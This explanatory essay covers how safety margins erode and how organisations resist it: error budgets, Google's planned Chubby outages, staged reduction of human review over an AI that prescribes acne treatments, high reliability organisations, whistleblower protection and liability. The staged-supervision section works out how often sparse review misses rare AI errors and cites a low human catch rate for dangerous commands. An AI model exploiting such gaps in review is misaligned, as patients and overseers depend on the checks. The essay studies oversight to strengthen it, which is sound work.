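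Managers set a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, this allows 43.2 minutes of failure, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. An automatic monitoring system measures the failures, so neither side can dispute the count. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains, but must stop when it is gone. A network failure that is nobody's fault also counts against the budget.

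Suppose a service uses all 43.2 minutes of its error budget every month, and engineers then halve its failures. Developers can use the 21.6 minutes saved to release faster or shorten tests. If they use them all, users see as much downtime as before, and the offset share is 100%. Google accepts this. In O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss says that developers would ideally use the whole budget to launch things quickly. The budget is meant to keep the offset share from exceeding 100%.

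For a website, new features can be worth more than extra reliability. Google points out that someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. For a service that earns $1 million, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about $900 in revenue, so if the improvement costs more than that, Google would rather spend the money on new features. This calculation doesn't apply when a failure kills someone.

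An error budget also gives little indication of how bad the worst event could be. Google compares a fault that hides users' profile pictures with one that shows their private contacts to strangers. Both might cause the same number of errors, but Google would shut down the whole service to stop the second. Falzone and Treynor Sloss accept that error budgets do not suit privacy breaches or lost data, for which the budget has to be zero.

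Total harm can also grow while a service stays within its budget. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. If it grows to 25 million requests a day, it may fail 2,500 and still meet the target. A budget that counts failures as a share of requests limits only the failure rate, so limiting total harm requires a budget with a fixed number of failures.

The simplest way to relax an error budget is to change the target. Google lets teams do this if they have trouble launching new features. Going from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the monthly downtime allowance from 43 minutes to 3.6 hours. The team does have to write down the new target, whereas a crew that gradually shortens its inspections may never notice the change.

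The error budget also depends on somebody having the authority to stop a release. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts all changes except urgent and security fixes when a service has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and almost inevitably lead to a series of broken releases. Slowing down before the budget runs out avoids some of this.

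### Breaking a service on purpose

Google found that a service could be too reliable for its users' good. Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on different computers coordinate their work, failed so rarely that engineers began building other services that assumed it never would. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, people rely on the performance they get rather than on what the owner has promised. Google therefore checks each quarter whether real failures have brought Chubby's availability down to its target. If they haven't, engineers deliberately take it offline. A 99.99% target, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, so after three minutes of real failures engineers could switch Chubby off for up to ten more. Any new service that can't cope without Chubby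 then breaks during a short planned outage, while engineers are ready to restore Chubby.

This remedy directly counters the effect described by the law of stretched systems, because it stops people from building on reliability that nobody promised them. It makes failures slightly more common to limit the worst event, in which everything that depends on Chubby fails at once. It is also close to what Rasmussen recommended, since it lets engineers practise near the boundary. Google's account describes one company's experience and includes no comparison to show how many large outages the practice prevented.

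Planned outages make sense only where a short failure does little damage. A hospital could rehearse working without its computer records for an hour, but it could not switch off a patient's ventilator as a test. Managers will also be tempted to cancel the outages after a few years without a failure, although that is when engineers are most likely to have forgotten why Google's Chubby lock service needs them.

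### Loosening supervision in stages

An organisation can also reduce its checks gradually as evidence builds up. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

If the doctor finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the AI could still be making a mistake with up to 3% of patients, by the 3/*n* rule. After 500 cases with no mistakes found, that upper limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 167.

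| True error rate | Chance of 100 clean cases | Chance of 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Reviewing 500 cases is enough to catch an AI that often makes mistakes, but an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 times would probably pass. If it then treated 100,000 patients a year, it would make about 100 mistakes. That may be acceptable when the treatment is a skin cream. If the state also limits the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, that list will probably do more than the 500 reviews to limit how severe the worst mistake can be.

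The bound also holds only if the doctor notices every mistake. If the doctor misses half of them, 500 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If the doctor caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission experiment, the bound would be 4.4%. A doctor examining 500 prescriptions will probably do much better, but the state could check how many mistakes the doctor catches by slipping in a few wrong prescriptions.

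Weekly samples reveal rare problems slowly. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 50, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The doctor will take about 20 weeks on average to find the first mistake, and by then the AI will have made about 20 mistakes. Sampling can still show whether common mistakes are becoming more frequent, but it is a poor way to catch a rare and serious one.

Staged supervision has one advantage over the repeated cuts in checking described earlier, each of which made the system more dangerous. Having a doctor review prescriptions after the AI issues them, rather than before, does not change how often the AI is wrong. The first 100 cases therefore remain good evidence of the AI's error rate, although its mistakes now reach patients. That evidence goes out of date if the company changes the model, treats different patients or adds stronger drugs.

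*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a company carrying a good record over to new conditions. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8 airliner. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A count of patients is also a weaker condition than the engine shutdown rate behind the ETOPS limits, because it shows how long the AI has been working rather than how well. Regulators can strengthen a staged scheme by stating in advance how many mistakes would delay the next stage or bring back full review. Without a provision for restoring full review, the scheme only schedules the removal of supervision. After a few years without incident, the obvious next steps would be to review a smaller weekly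 sample and to extend the list of nearly 200 common medications that Utah already lets an AI renew.

### High reliability organisations and their critics

Some researchers have looked for organisations that seem to resist drift. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams, and called them high reliability organisations. They concluded that people in such organisations agree on the importance of both safety and performance, let junior staff act in emergencies, learn from near misses, and duplicate important equipment and checks.

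Dulac and colleagues doubt that the label means much. By one definition, an organisation qualifies if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous business would qualify, because it could in principle fail every second. They prefer to compare accidents for the same activity over the same period, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is quite dangerous.

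They also think the researchers chose organisations where safety is unusually easy to put first. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. Most companies have to weigh safety against production every day. In Rasmussen's terms, these organisations may have kept their margins because the cost gradient was weak, in which case their example would not help a company under strong commercial pressure.

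The sociologist Charles Perrow reached almost the opposite conclusion in his normal accident theory. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that adding safety devices makes such systems more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept this criticism of added devices but find Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can also make systems simpler and separate their parts.

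In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) repeat much of this critique, including the complaint that researchers confuse reliability with safety. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) applies it to hospitals, arguing that they would prevent more harm by designing the whole system for safety than by copying high reliability organisations. She credits the systems approach with much lower accident rates in aviation, but aviation also gained better engines, instruments and training over the same decades, so we can't tell from its record how much the approach contributed.

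One practice from aircraft carriers is worth copying. Even the most junior sailor can call off a landing but cannot order a pilot to land in doubtful conditions, so a sailor's mistake wastes time and fuel rather than causing deaths. The practice reduces failures per landing and can prevent the worst ones. It would weaken if officers began to criticise sailors for stopping landings that would have been safe, which becomes more likely the longer a ship goes without an accident.

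Kroll and colleagues recommend similar changes for organisations that build or use AI. They want senior posts for safety staff, rewards for people who habitually find fault, and a critical review after every near miss. They expect these measures to improve safety, but they think the work will always need to continue.

### Protecting people who speak up

Insiders often see the safety margin shrinking before anyone else. In the confidence trap simulation, the disaster did not happen when insiders went public earlier. Legal protection for whistleblowers is meant to have the same effect by making it less risky to speak. It is most useful against the worst event and does little about ordinary failures, which everyone can already see.

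Whistleblower protection has to cover contractors as well as employees. Dulac and colleagues quote an analysis of NASA that found that contractors' staff had more difficulty reporting bad news, because their firm could lose a major customer. A law against dismissing whistleblowers doesn't remove that risk, since the customer can still choose another supplier the next year.

A duty to report can work without relying on anyone's courage. Ontario closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and private companies took over the work. The province did not require them to tell the relevant ministries when they found bacteria, so the officials who were supposed to act on the results no longer received them. Contaminated water later made 2,400 people ill in the town of Walkerton, and seven died.

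Whistleblower protection and a duty to report don't help when insiders see nothing unusual. The Alaska Airlines mechanics did not report that they were greasing the tail screw in the dark, because they had always done it that way. Marginal creep therefore weakens whistleblowing even if the law stays the same, because after many safe years fewer people remember the old standard. Comparing current practice with a written record of that standard would help insiders see what has changed.

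### Making the owner pay

Liability weakens the incentive to take risks, because a company that has to compensate everyone it harms no longer gains by passing danger on to other people. Drivers in the speed calculation went much faster when other people bore most of the loss. Liability makes the company bear that loss, which limits total harm. But it does not require the company to keep the whole safety gain, and the company may still find it worthwhile to run the system faster even if it pays for every accident.

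Liability works worst for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $100 million that causes $1 billion of damage pays at most a tenth, so it has too little reason to prevent an accident of that size, even if it takes great care over small ones. In Gan's model of the AI race, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half when each company bears all the harm from the danger it adds, but no court could collect the damages after a real catastrophe. Legislators can require companies to carry insurance, which raises the amount available to victims and gives insurers a reason to inspect the companies they cover.

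A long safe period weakens this remedy too. With few claims to pay, insurers compete by cutting premiums and asking fewer questions, much as they competed for ships in the 1980s. Companies can also point to their good record when they ask legislators to cap damages.

Liability can work against the other remedies. A company that expects lawsuits may avoid writing down its near misses, because a victim's lawyer could use the record in court. A regulator can reduce this conflict by not punishing people for mistakes they report promptly, while still making the company pay for the harm.
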